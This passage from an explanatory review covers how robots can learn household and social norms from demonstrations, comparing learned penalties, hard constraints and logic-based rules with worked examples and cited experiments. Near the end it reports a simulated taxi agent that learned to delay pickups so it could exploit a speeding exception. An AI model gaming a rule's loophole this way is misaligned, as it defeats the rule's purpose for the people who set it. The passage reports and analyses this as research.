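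*CUPID* (2025) describes a more direct case, although its robot copied actions and didn't learn a reward. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf, sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but sideways pulls occurred more often in front of a white background. The researchers tested the robot with that background and traced its failures to the demonstrations that paired the background with a sideways pull. Filtering out half of the data, including many of those demonstrations, left a better balanced set and raised the success rate to 84%.

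Other researchers keep the learned reward unchanged and change how the robot applies it. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose behind the demonstrations, then matches each new situation to a training situation that is equivalent for that purpose. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this method worked better than matching situations by appearance or by general similarity of meaning. It presumably depends on inferring the purpose correctly, which may be harder for an unwritten norm than for moving objects on a table.

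### The same norm everywhere

When the budget for collecting demonstrations of a norm is limited, it is better to vary the floor plans, furniture and tasks before recording more trips in the same rooms. But all the theorems about several environments assume that the experts share one reward. A researcher who visits different households for variety will probably find different norms as well.

Suppose the first family minds being walked in on and has its bathroom behind the right door, so the housekeeper goes left 95% of the time. A second family doesn't mind and has its bathroom behind the left door, so the housekeeper there has no reason to prefer either door and goes left half the time. A learner that fits one shared reward, with a weight for the left door and a penalty for entering the occupied bathroom, can match both households perfectly. The weight and the penalty must add up to 3 to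 explain the first household and be equal to explain the second, so the learner sets both to 1.5.

Neither family has such a reward, and more data from the two houses would never reveal the mistake. If the first family moves to a house with the bathroom on the left, the robot will walk in on them half the time, whereas their housekeeper would do so 5% of the time. It would have been safer to record the same housekeeper, working for the same family, with the rooms rearranged.

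## Prohibitions as penalties and as constraints

Even if a robot learns a norm from the right housekeeper in the right house, it can store the norm in a form that fails on its next errand. Suppose the quicker way to the laundry room is through a bathroom that someone is using. A towel delivery earns 5 points through the bathroom and 3 along the corridor if only speed counts. The housekeeper takes the corridor because the person in the bathroom would mind. A robot that knows the points for speed can explain her choice by a penalty of 4 for entering the bathroom, which leaves that route worth 1 point, less than the corridor's 3.

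Speed matters more when the robot takes frozen food to the freezer, which is also in the laundry room, because the food can thaw. The bathroom route now earns 9, while the corridor still earns 3. The penalty reduces the 9 to 5, which is still more than 3, so the robot walks in on someone. If it had learned that an occupied bathroom is off limits, it would take the corridor on both errands.

This kind of off-limits rule is a constraint. The robot keeps it separate from the reward, so no amount of reward can outweigh it. Constraints are harder to learn than penalties, and some norms should give way when the stakes are high enough.

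### Inferring a prohibition from a missed opportunity

A constrained MDP adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost function c, which is never negative, and a budget b. The robot looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b.

If the budget b is 0, the constraint is hard, and the robot may never do anything that has a cost. If b is above 0, the constraint is soft, and the robot may incur some cost as long as the expected total stays within b.

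Planning programs usually solve this problem by maximising r − λc, where λ is a multiplier. They raise λ while the robot is over budget and lower it while the robot is under budget. If entering the bathroom has a cost of 1, λ must exceed 2 for the towels and 6 for the frozen food. A learned penalty is in effect a constraint whose multiplier is fixed at a value that suited the old task.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) works backwards from demonstrations to the cost function. It normally assumes that the designer has already supplied the task reward, so the demonstrations only have to reveal what the experts would not do to earn it. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the evidence through the advantage of an action,

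A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the task reward the expert can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is what she could expect if she first took action a and then acted as usual. In the hallway, V is 3 and Q for the bathroom door is 5, so the advantage, Q − V, is 2. When the expert always avoids an action with a positive advantage, she gives up reward. If she is otherwise optimal, a constraint must be stopping her, so the learner assigns the action a higher expected cost than her own choices. The learner doesn't assign this higher cost to an avoided action that would have earned no more than her own choices, because the reward already explains why she avoids it.

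Ordinary IRL doesn't make this distinction. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) treat social norms as constraints. They point out that the states an expert never visits include both forbidden states and merely unrewarding ones. An IRL agent that later ends up in these states may break a rule because it has learned only that they are all unattractive.

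However, ICRL misses any prohibition that the expert was never tempted to break. Suppose the family also forbids going through the baby's room, a slow route worth 1 point. The housekeeper's trips contain no evidence of this rule. If the family later moves the freezer next to the baby's room, the robot will go straight through.

The inference also depends on the designer's reward being right. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert who takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is sitting on the shorter one. A learner whose simulator contains no lion sees only that the expert passed up the shorter route, so it marks the short bridge as forbidden. Avoiding that bridge helps the learner survive, but the same evidence can come from a norm, a danger or a mistake in the reward. The housekeeper may avoid the bathroom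 because its floor is slippery, and the robot would then keep out even when the bathroom is empty and the floor is dry.

### Penalties are easier to learn

An ICRL program has to adjust the cost function, the multiplier and the robot's policy together, and each depends on the others. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) merge the cost and the multiplier into a single correction to the reward, which an ordinary IRL program can learn. This method matched or outperformed earlier ICRL methods on simulated robot-control benchmarks, and it was easier to implement and tune.

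Keeping constraints separate may still be worthwhile despite that evidence. Yue and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested learned constraints in the environment where those constraints were learned. A penalty of 4 and an outright ban produce the same towel trips there, so such tests can't show any advantage of a ban.

Yue and colleagues call the penalty method inverse reward correction (IRC). Given the task reward r, it looks for a correction Δr that makes the expert's policy optimal for r + Δr. They bound the number of samples that each method needs, leaving out logarithmic terms:

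IRC: 4γ²R² |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

ICRL: γ²σ² |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

R is the largest possible reward, ε is the target accuracy, and σ combines several constants. The bound for ICRL has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. The extra samples are needed to estimate each action's advantage, which is used to determine whether an unused action was a temptation. The constant σ also grows as the smallest non-zero advantage shrinks, because a weak temptation is easy to confuse with no temptation. If the bathroom saved half as much time, the bound would roughly quadruple.

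These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that ICRL needs 100 times as much data. They also assume that the learner can query any state and action to learn what happens next and what the expert would do there. Recordings of a housekeeper are less informative because she never enters most of the states that a robot might need to query.

### Taking the prohibition to a new task

The extra data helps keep the robot safe in other environments. Yue and colleagues prove that, with a hard constraint, a cost function learned by ICRL keeps the robot away from every action that is a forbidden temptation in both the old and the new environment. They also show that a reward correction fails to do so if the change of environment raises the forbidden action's value, relative to the alternatives, by more than the margin the penalty left in the old environment.

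In their numerical example, the goal is worth 10, γ is 0.7, and a forbidden square has a penalty of 3. At the junction before that square, going through it is worth 1.9 and going around is worth 2.4, so the robot goes around. They then double the value of the goal and make some squares unreliable to move from. Going through is now worth 6.8 and going around about 4.0, so the robot goes through. Doubling the goal's value would have caused this by itself, since going around would then be worth only 4.8. But doubling the only reward in a task is like changing its units, and it shouldn't affect which rules the robot obeys.

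The experiments used four 7-by-7 grids and a programmed expert. In the original grids, the reward for reaching the goal was 1 and 5% of moves went in a random direction. In the new grids, the rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15, and 10% of moves were random. IRC learned faster than ICRL in the original grids. In the new grids, IRC's corrections led the robot into forbidden squares, while the ICRL robot's violations fell to zero and its reward approached the expert's.

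Most of this change was in scale. Dividing the new rewards by 2, 7, 7 and 15 would have restored the original problem, apart from slightly less reliable movement, and the old penalties might then have worked. So these grids clearly show the risk of reusing a penalty after rescaling the reward, but they are weaker evidence about tasks that differ in substance, such as those involving towels and frozen food.

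Another test raised the goal's value gradually, this time with a soft constraint. The penalty kept the robot within its budget at values of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 but not at 1.6 or above, while the constraint did so at every value up to 2, the highest tested. Yue and colleagues also used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. They increased its reward by 10% and added noise to its observations. IRC again learned faster at first but didn't prevent violations after the change, and ICRL transferred better. They ran this test with only three random seeds.

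Multiplying the learned penalty by a thousand would work only if the program had penalized the occupied bathroom and nothing else. Learned corrections tend to include small penalties elsewhere, and a penalty of 0.01 on a harmless stretch of corridor would grow to 10 and put the corridor off limits as well.

Soft constraints have weaknesses of their own. With a discount factor below 1, a robot can bring any violation within its budget by putting it off. If γ is 0.9, the budget is 0.1 and walking in costs 1, the robot may walk in once 22 steps have passed. A change in dynamics can also open a gap between the learned cost and the true one. Suppose the budget is 0.8 and entering a square really costs 1. A learned cost of 0.85 explains the expert's avoidance equally well. If the step into the square now succeeds only 90% of the time, the true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over budget, but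 the learned one is 0.765, so the robot tries it. (A discount that applies equally to all these numbers doesn't affect the comparison.)

### Constraints that forbid too much

The safest constraint forbids everything the expert never did, and a robot that learned it would be useless in a new house. Yue and colleagues therefore also ask when a learned constraint allows nearly optimal behaviour in a new environment. They assume that the true constraint stays the same, that the expert is noisy, and that the robot has some minimum chance of reaching every permitted state whatever it does. The loss is then at most

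ε = (2/η) · max{ ½ d² sin²θ, 2ε₁/σ }.

Here d is the error in the learned cost, the angle θ measures how much the dynamics of the two environments differ, and ε₁ is the loss that would result if only the rewards changed. The constants η and σ depend on the problem, and this σ is unrelated to the one in the sample bound. If the first term is larger, raising θ from 6° to 60° makes the bound about 69 times as large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose work this result builds on, found that a wide angle helps when both environments supply demonstrations. With a single expert, the angle is between the training environment and the new one, so a small angle is better.

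Anwar and colleagues tested whether robots with different bodies could share a constraint. Their method trains a neural network ζ(s, a) to output a number near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones, and models the probability of an expert's trip τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(β r(τ)) · ζ(τ),

where ζ(τ) multiplies the outputs for all the steps. The program trains a robot under the current constraint, compares its trips with the expert's, and lowers ζ for the actions that only the robot takes. An extra term pushes ζ back towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as it can while still explaining the demonstrations. The intended budget is zero, but the network's outputs never quite reach 1, which gives every action at least a tiny cost. Anwar and colleagues therefore set the budget slightly above zero.

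They learned the constraint from an Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Walking backwards was easier, so they made a region behind the start off limits. They then gave the learned constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a Point robot, which earned reward for moving in a circle. Both reached expert-level performance.

Two comparison methods also kept the new robots out of the forbidden region, but those robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint, apparently because the learned constraints ruled out too many harmless actions. One of the two methods had done as well as ICRL on the original Ant. Testing in the training environment couldn't have revealed that the constraints were too broad, just as it couldn't reveal that a penalty was too small.

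The researchers helped the constraint transfer from the Ant robot to the Point robot by training it only on position, because the Ant's other measurements had no counterpart in the Point. The rule was about position, but for a social norm, a designer may not know which measurements to keep.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to separate the constraint from the task automatically. Their method, transferable-constraint learning (TCL), doesn't need the task reward, only a list of the measurements it may depend on, such as the tray's distance from its destination. IRL first infers a total reward from the demonstrations. TCL then looks for the task reward that comes closest to reproducing the expert's behaviour by itself, and treats the remainder as the constraint:

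total reward = task reward + remainder.

For a new task, a designer writes a new task reward, and the planner readjusts the multiplier on the old constraint. TCL limits the cost at every step, so the robot can't offset one serious violation with low costs at other steps. It sets the limit at the highest cost in the demonstrations, so one careless demonstration could permanently loosen the rule.

In the main simulation, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15°. A programmed expert gave 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the researchers tested the result in 6,000 settings with three kinds of object. TCL succeeded up to 89.1% of the time. With new objects, its success rate was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method, Anwar and colleagues' ICRL. ICRL and two other methods worked well enough with start and goal positions like those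 in the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply when the object changed.

The other two simulations required a robot to follow a wall at a set distance and to wipe a curved surface with enough force. TCL had the lowest rate of violations in both. Jang and colleagues found that the constraints learned by the other methods correlated strongly with the true task reward, while TCL's correlation was near zero. The other methods' constraints had partly encoded the task, which would explain why they interfered when the task changed. A real robot arm using TCL also carried a T-shaped object after learning from demonstrations with a bar, although these demonstrations too came from a trained program rather than a person.

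### Norms that should yield

Suppose the washing machine is flooding the laundry room, so going through the bathroom is now worth 40 points, while the corridor is still worth 3. A robot with a hard constraint still takes the corridor, although even the person in the bathroom would presumably prefer to be interrupted. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia et al., 2021) raises the same problem with a driver who must decide whether to break the speed limit in an emergency.

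A budget above zero doesn't solve this problem. A robot that may walk in on one trip in ten will use all of that allowance on the trips where walking in gains the most, so in a week without floods it will walk in for the sake of frozen food.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, use "soft" in another sense. Each of their soft constraints carries a penalty in proportion to the gravity of breaking it, and the robot minimises the sum of the penalties while pursuing its task. Formally, they subtract a learned penalty from a known reward:

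R_constrained = R_known − R_penalty.

Each term is a weighted sum of features, including features for particular states and actions. The program learns the penalty weights by comparing feature counts, as CNIRL does. Because the known reward stays fixed, the penalties are in the same units as that reward, and the robot can weigh them against its task.

In their test grids, the agent receives a reward of −4 for a straight move, +10 for reaching the goal, and −50 for breaking a constraint. With these values, it will walk up to 12 extra squares to avoid a violation. That limit may be about right for a minor traffic rule, but it would be appalling for a rule against running people over. On a small grid where every detour is short, the agent's behaviour would look the same in both cases.

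The method is a form of IRC with a more explicit purpose, so it has the weakness that Yue and colleagues describe. Glazier and colleagues partly address differences of scale by converting each penalty into a probability that a constraint exists, based on how large the penalty is relative to the spread of the learned rewards. These probabilities can be compared across environments, but they measure how confident the robot can be that a constraint exists rather than how much the constraint matters.

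The 2021 paper adds a psychological model of how people make trade-offs, in which a person attends to one consideration at a time and preferences build up as attention moves between them. For example, someone choosing lunch might think about taste 55% of the time and health 45%. Glazier and colleagues use the model to balance the demands of the task against the constraints, and they want it to capture people's irrational choices as well as their sensible ones. This makes sense for predicting a driver's behaviour, but it is less useful for a robot that is supposed to follow norms, since people's irrational choices include forgetting those norms.

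### Telling a hard norm from a costly one

An observer can tell whether the housekeeper treats entering the bathroom as forbidden or merely penalized only when she has a strong reason to go in. The table gives the noisy-expert formula's results for the three errands, with β set to 1.

| Errand | Gain from the bathroom route | Enters if the penalty is 4 | Enters if the penalty is 20 | Enters if it is forbidden |
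|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | 2 | 12% | Almost never | Never |
| Frozen food | 6 | 88% | Almost never | Never |
| Flood | 37 | Almost always | Almost always | Never |

Seeing twenty towel trips along the corridor would multiply the odds of a ban, relative to a penalty of 4, by about 13. Seeing two trips with frozen food would multiply them by about 70. But neither errand would help the robot much in distinguishing a ban from a penalty of 20, however many trips it watched. To tell those two apart, it needs to see how people act during a flood.

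Demonstrations must therefore include temptations about as large as those the robot will face. They can never prove that a norm is absolute, but if the housekeeper has passed up gains of 100 to follow it and no errand will ever offer the robot more than 50, the robot can treat the norm as a hard constraint. To learn that a norm can be outweighed, the robot needs examples of a compliant expert breaking it, and it has to know what she stood to gain.

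Such occasions are rare in recordings of everyday life and impractical to stage. A hard-constraint learner also handles them badly. Under Anwar and colleagues' formula, a trip that contains a forbidden action has a probability of zero, so a single dash through the bathroom during a flood makes the learner reject the ban entirely, unless the state records the flood. A momentary lapse by the housekeeper would have the same effect.

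A norm may also allow exceptions for some reasons and not others, regardless of how much the violator gains. Most people would excuse a driver who speeds to a hospital with a dying passenger, but not one who speeds to close a very profitable deal. If the two drivers value their gains equally, no single penalty fits both judgments. A hard constraint with an exception for medical emergencies fits both, provided the designer has included emergencies in the state. To learn the exception from behaviour, a robot would need demonstrations in which the gains are similar but the reasons differ. Asking the family what they would want in a flood would usually be easier.

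## The argument that a reward function cannot represent a norm

A robot can apply an exception for emergencies only if its state records the emergency. Many norms depend on facts that the present situation doesn't show, such as who opened a door or what a patient asked for an hour ago. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) concludes from such norms that IRL alone can't teach a machine to behave ethically.

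Part of their argument is that people judge an action by asking what the agent intended, what its reasons were, which norm applied, and what it would have done in other circumstances. Someone who calls a nurse for a person in pain and someone who rushes over to hold the person's hand may be following the same norm through very different actions. A robot that has learned to stand in line may be unable to explain whether it is waiting for a ticket or just doing what people do there. Arnold and colleagues want robots to give such explanations so that people can dispute and correct them, but a reward function contains only numbers.

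The rest of their case is mathematical, and it concerns norms that refer to the past or the future.

### Two histories, one state

For example, a robot might follow the norm "if you opened the door, close it before you leave". On both Monday and Tuesday, it finishes cleaning a bedroom and the door is open. On Monday the robot opened the door, so it should close it. On Tuesday the family had already propped the door open for the cat, so the robot should leave it open.

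The robot, the room and the door are in the same state on both days, so a reward computed from the present state and action can't distinguish the days. Suppose the effort of closing the door subtracts 1 point from the reward. The robot then closes the door on both days if the penalty for leaving it open is above 1, and on neither day if the penalty is below 1. A bonus for closing doors doesn't help, because the robot would earn it on Tuesday too. An IRL program given a housekeeper's demonstrations from equal numbers of both kinds of day would estimate a penalty of exactly 1, and the robot would close the door at random, half the time.

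Arnold and colleagues construct a similar case with three states. The robot repeatedly passes through the middle state, where two norms together require it to alternate between two actions. No reward over these states can make it alternate, because an MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Arnold and colleagues put the resulting failure rate at 50%, which seems too low. Each choice determines which norm applies on the next pass, so a robot that always makes the same choice is wrong every time, except possibly the first. The robot does best by choosing at random, which gives a 50% failure rate.

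### A state with a memory

The obvious reply is to add an entry to the state that records whether the robot opened the door. The situations on Monday and Tuesday are then different states, and an ordinary reward function can represent the norm. If the reward function subtracts 3 points for leaving the door open when the entry is "yes" and nothing when it is "no", the robot closes the door on Monday and leaves it open on Tuesday.

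Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, accept that this works but think it misses the point. Before a robot has learned a norm, its designers don't know what the norm will require it to remember. If they did, they would nearly know the norm already. Having the robot store its whole history isn't practical either, because it would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned in one state to another.

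Kasenberg and colleagues concede that a program could solve this problem by learning what to remember while it learns the reward. It could use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, although people would find the network's memory hard to interpret. Scheutz and Little mention reward machines, which programs can learn and which switch between reward functions as a task moves from one stage to the next. The objection therefore holds for a reward defined on a fixed description of the present, but not for rewards in general.

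Even with memory, however, we can't tell from a reward which norm it serves. The 3-point penalty fits both a rule about keeping bedrooms warm and a rule about leaving things as you found them. The two rules differ if the robot closes a door it found open, because only the second requires the robot to open it again. But the written rule "if you opened the door, close it" doesn't state its purpose either. The demand for reasons is therefore a problem for explicit rules too, unless someone supplies the reasons.

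### The consent experiment

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the objection with a simulated caregiving robot. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of consenting to care and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent. The robot should follow each signal until a new one arrives. Its state records only any signal given on the current step and whether the robot gave care on the previous step, which makes six states. A program that obeyed the norm supplied 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard IRL program then learned a reward for each of the six states. In each of 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

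The experiment supports the objection less than it seems, because the robot's own last action can serve as its memory. A robot that obeys each new signal and otherwise repeats its last action follows the norm without error, and its choices depend only on the current state. A reward of 1 for each of those choices would produce this behaviour. The IRL program couldn't find such a reward because it scored states, not actions. The patient's signals don't depend on what the robot does, so the possible next states depend only on whether the robot gives or withholds care, not on its current state. A state-only reward must therefore favour the same action in every state, or favour neither. A robot that always gives care, or never does, is wrong about half the time, which matches the result.

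So the experiment mainly shows a drawback of making rewards depend only on the state, a restriction that also helps them transfer to new dynamics. The solution that uses the last action is also fragile, because a robot that gives care once by mistake will keep giving it until the next signal. A robot that remembered the signal would correct itself. The bedroom has no such record of the past, so the door example is still valid.

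### Inferring rules from behaviour

Kasenberg and colleagues propose norm inference, which looks for a logical formula that explains the demonstrations. They use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X for "at the next step", G for "now and always", F for "now or at some later time", and U for "until". The door norm becomes

G(opens → (¬leaves U closed)).

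In words, whenever the robot opens the door, it doesn't leave until the door is closed. A program can turn this formula into a small diagram with one state for "free to leave" and another for "must close the door first". The robot tracks its position in the diagram as well as in the room, and its position in the diagram is the memory that the reward lacked. The designer only has to supply propositions about the present, such as "opens" and "closed", and the formula determines what the robot must remember.

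To compare formulas, the program measures how badly behaviour violates each one. The measure is the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete from a recording for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Three steps in a forbidden room therefore score about 3. The program searches for short formulas that the experts violate much less than a random agent would. The comparison with a random agent eliminates formulas such as "the door is open or it isn't", which nobody can violate. The search uses genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates.

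This measure can badly underrate some violations. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and the robot goes on giving care for ten steps. Deleting only the step where the patient withdraws consent makes the rest of the recording acceptable, so the measure rates ten steps of unwanted care no worse than one.

Kasenberg and colleagues never ran norm inference on the consent task because the formula for consent is long and they expected the search to take a long time. They instead ran the method on demonstrators that followed no norm. In each of 50 trials, the demonstrator was a program that maximised random rewards on a grid of 16 squares, where 20% of moves went in the wrong direction. In many trials, an agent that followed the inferred rules earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

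They draw a comparison with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, whether or not it has them. On this view, it makes sense to assume that a demonstrator follows norms. If it does, the learner can represent its behaviour, and if it is pursuing rewards instead, the learner loses little. The grids give some support to the claim that little is lost, but the claim about representing norm-following behaviour rests on theory, since the two methods were never tested on the same task.

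### When norms conflict

A demonstrator who follows several norms must sometimes break one to keep another. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), a program receives the norms as temporal formulas and learns only their relative importance. It assumes that the demonstrator minimises

w₁ · Viol₁ + w₂ · Viol₂ + … ,

where Viol is the violation cost described above and each w is the weight of a norm. It then adjusts the weights until the behaviour they predict is as close as possible to the demonstrations.

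The test used a grid of 9 squares. One norm required the agent to be in a good square at all times, and another required it to stay out of a bad square that lay on the direct route there. The right behaviour depends on the ratio of the second norm's weight to the first's. Below about 1.8, the agent should go through the bad square. Between 1.8 and 9.5, it should go around through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14, it should take the longest way around. Above 14, it should not try to reach the good square.

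Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of weights from each range and gave the learner ten demonstrations of ten steps. They also added two distracting norms that required the opposite of the real ones. In three of the four cases, the learner gave the distracting norms almost no weight and matched the demonstrator's policy in every square. In the fourth, it gave some weight to avoiding the good square and chose the wrong action in some squares.

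The learned weights were less accurate than the learned behaviour. In the first case the true ratio was 1 and the learned ratio was about 0.5. Both are below 1.8, so the difference had no effect on this grid. On a grid where the detour becomes worthwhile at 0.75, the demonstrator would go around the bad square and the learner would walk through it. Writing norms as formulas therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity that affects learned rewards. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that more varied demonstrations would help. They also acknowledge that the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, which makes the method impractical for real robots.

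### Attaching rules to contexts

A rule also needs a context. Talking is fine in a boardroom but may not be in a library, and a robot walking from one to the other may be unsure which rules apply. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle attach two numbers to each rule, for example

in the library, talking is permitted [0.27, 0.64].

The lower number is the weight of the evidence for the rule, and the upper number is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents what the learner doesn't know. This way of handling uncertainty comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which, unlike ordinary probability, distinguishes evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence.

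A learner with no evidence starts at [0, 1]. Each observation moves both numbers towards 1 if it supports the rule and towards 0 if it doesn't. If each observation has a weight of 0.1, two people who endorse talking move the interval to [0.19, 1], and a third who objects moves it to about [0.17, 0.9].

In one survey study, 100 people looked at pictures of everyday places and listed what one may, must and must not do there. In another, 360 people judged 14 actions for each place. The answers varied greatly with context. Of the permitted actions that people listed most often, 84% came up for only one of the eight places. Sarathy and colleagues then fed the judgments to two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. One agent's location was always certain, while the other's was uncertain near the boardroom door.

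| Is it permitted? | Survey answer "yes" | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure near the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

The agent that was unsure of its context counted observations near the door as evidence about both places. The extra data narrowed its intervals for talking, which made it more confident but less accurate, since neither interval contains the survey figure. The agent that knew its context still had the interval [0, 1] for computers in the boardroom. A robot could take that interval as a reason to ask someone, and a reward function usually lacks this useful property.

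Sarathy and colleagues treat the survey answers as if they were observations of behaviour, which makes the task easier because a "no" is direct evidence against a permission. Behaviour is harder to interpret, since someone sitting quietly in a library may still be allowed to talk, and someone talking may be breaking the rule.

### Rules with exceptions

Symplex, Deane and Ray's 2025 system, learns rules in simulated traffic. A reinforcement learner looks for a high-reward action that no expert took, and the system marks it as suspect. A second program then looks for a general rule that covers it, which a person can inspect and redirect. Symplex changes the learner's reward to penalise breaking that rule, then repeats the cycle. In the test, it learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light.

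Deane and Ray then added a pothole that the car could avoid only by leaving the road. Under an absolute ban on leaving the road, the car would be stuck. Symplex learned a second rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty, as it does with newer rules, so the car left the road, went around the pothole and returned.

The paper is a short abstract with one worked example and no measured success rates. The exception exists only as a difference between two penalties, so a bad enough traffic jam could also send the car off the road. Giving priority to the rule a robot learned most recently is risky, because that rule isn't always the most important.

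Scheutz and Little's learner, which treats an action as obligatory until it sees someone do something else, relies on plain bans and duties. They tested it in a simulated supermarket, where the agent had to reach the shopping baskets from any starting point. From 1,000 demonstrations by a trained program, it learned a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had to act. It then reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its own training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. A maximum-entropy IRL program took about 50 hours on the same task. It recovered the reward for reaching the baskets and the penalty for each step, but nothing that Scheutz and Little considered useful for learning norms.

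The rule learner never broke a norm, but the set-up guarantees this, because the learner may only take actions that a compliant expert took in the same state, and actions in this simulation always succeed. In most squares the learner just copies the expert. Scheutz and Little leave a comparison with behaviour cloning to future work. Many of the 278 obligations are probably just steps on the shortest route to the baskets.

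Their second algorithm comes closer to learning norms. It compares two complete shopping trips, finds the places visited on both, and lists what changed between them. From this it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and reach the exit. But it can't distinguish a norm that also applies in other shops, such as paying for the items, from something that shopping simply involves, such as putting an item in the basket.

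### The Pinocchio pipeline

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) makes this criticism with another example. If people take the elevator to the tenth floor, a learner of this kind may conclude that the stairs are forbidden. Alcaraz also objects that the method assumes no demonstrator is malicious and needs meaningful symbols. Without such symbols, it would produce rules such as "if you visited state x, you ought to visit state y".

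The thesis presents these as problems with IRL, but Scheutz and Little offer their method as an alternative to IRL. The assumption about demonstrators applies to both methods, but the elevator example is less of a problem for IRL, which can explain the choice by the time it saves. Alcaraz makes a stronger general objection to learning from rewards, that nobody can be sure what the agent has learned or whether it would deliberately break a norm. The thesis also rejects treating violations as penalties that a reward could outweigh.

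Its own system, π-NoCCHIO, uses a set of advisers that represent stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, and contribute arguments about when a norm applies. For example, if the norm forbids stopping on the road, the company's adviser argues that taxis are an exception, and the police adviser counters that the exception doesn't apply when there is parking nearby. The program works out which arguments hold up against the others and records a violation if the norm still applies and the taxi broke it.

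The taxi learns each action's expected reward and expected violations separately. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. In a simulated town of 100 squares with three norms, it learned to avoid violations while earning 77 of a possible 79 points. These norms and exceptions came from the designer rather than from demonstrations. The thesis also describes a program that extracts exceptions from data, but someone has to supply the norm itself.

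In one version of the town, an exception allowed the taxi to speed in the evening if it was carrying a passenger. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking anyone up. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to limit it. The taxi broke no rule, so even a readable set of rules can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. A human driver would understand that the exception was meant for passengers who were running late, and that delaying a pickup to use it would defeat its purpose.

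### Rules and rewards when circumstances change

There is little evidence that rules produce better behaviour in familiar contexts. Scheutz and Little's learner was much faster than IRL, but mostly because it copied the experts. Rules do have an advantage for norms that refer to the past, because a temporal formula determines what to remember, while an ordinary reward function has to be given that memory in advance. IRL with a learned memory might do as well, but none of these experiments compares the two.

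A rule can cover a new context if its conditions are general enough. "If you opened the door, close it" applies to doors the robot has never seen. But a learner can express an exception only in the vocabulary it has. Deane and Ray's system could learn about the pothole because its vocabulary already included a term for being just before one. A robot with no term for a sleeping guest can't learn a rule about sleeping guests, just as a reward function with no feature for sleeping guests can't penalise waking them.

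The same is true of new environments. Scheutz and Little admit that their obligations for individual squares depend on one shop's layout. A rule about paying should carry over to any shop where the robot can recognise that it has paid, but they have not yet tested this. Whoever installs the robot in a new shop must connect "paid" to what the robot's sensors detect there.

The case for rules is strongest when the norm itself changes. If the family decides that the robot should always close the bedroom door, someone can find the old rule and rewrite it. With a learned reward, someone would first have to work out which weights encode the old rule, and those weights may also affect other behaviour. But rewriting a rule may not be enough to change what the robot does. Alcaraz's taxi learned to cope when an operator unexpectedly enforced the speed limit despite an exception, because its training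 had included such interventions. It couldn't follow a norm added after training, because it had learned its values for the old norms. A robot that plans afresh from its current rules could follow the new norm at once, but such planning becomes very slow as the number of norms grows.

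## An experiment with human players: altruism learned in a cooking game

Most demonstrators in the experiments so far were programs written to obey a known norm. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used people instead in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They recorded 300 adults playing a cooking video game in which a player could make a sacrifice to help a neighbour. They used the recordings to learn a reward function for each of two cultural groups, then tested these functions in new kitchens and in a task about money.

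The researchers hope that an AI agent could pick up a community's values by watching its members, as a child does. When the University of Washington announced the results, senior author Rajesh Rao suggested that a company could use the approach to fit its model to a culture before deploying it there.

### Two unequal kitchens

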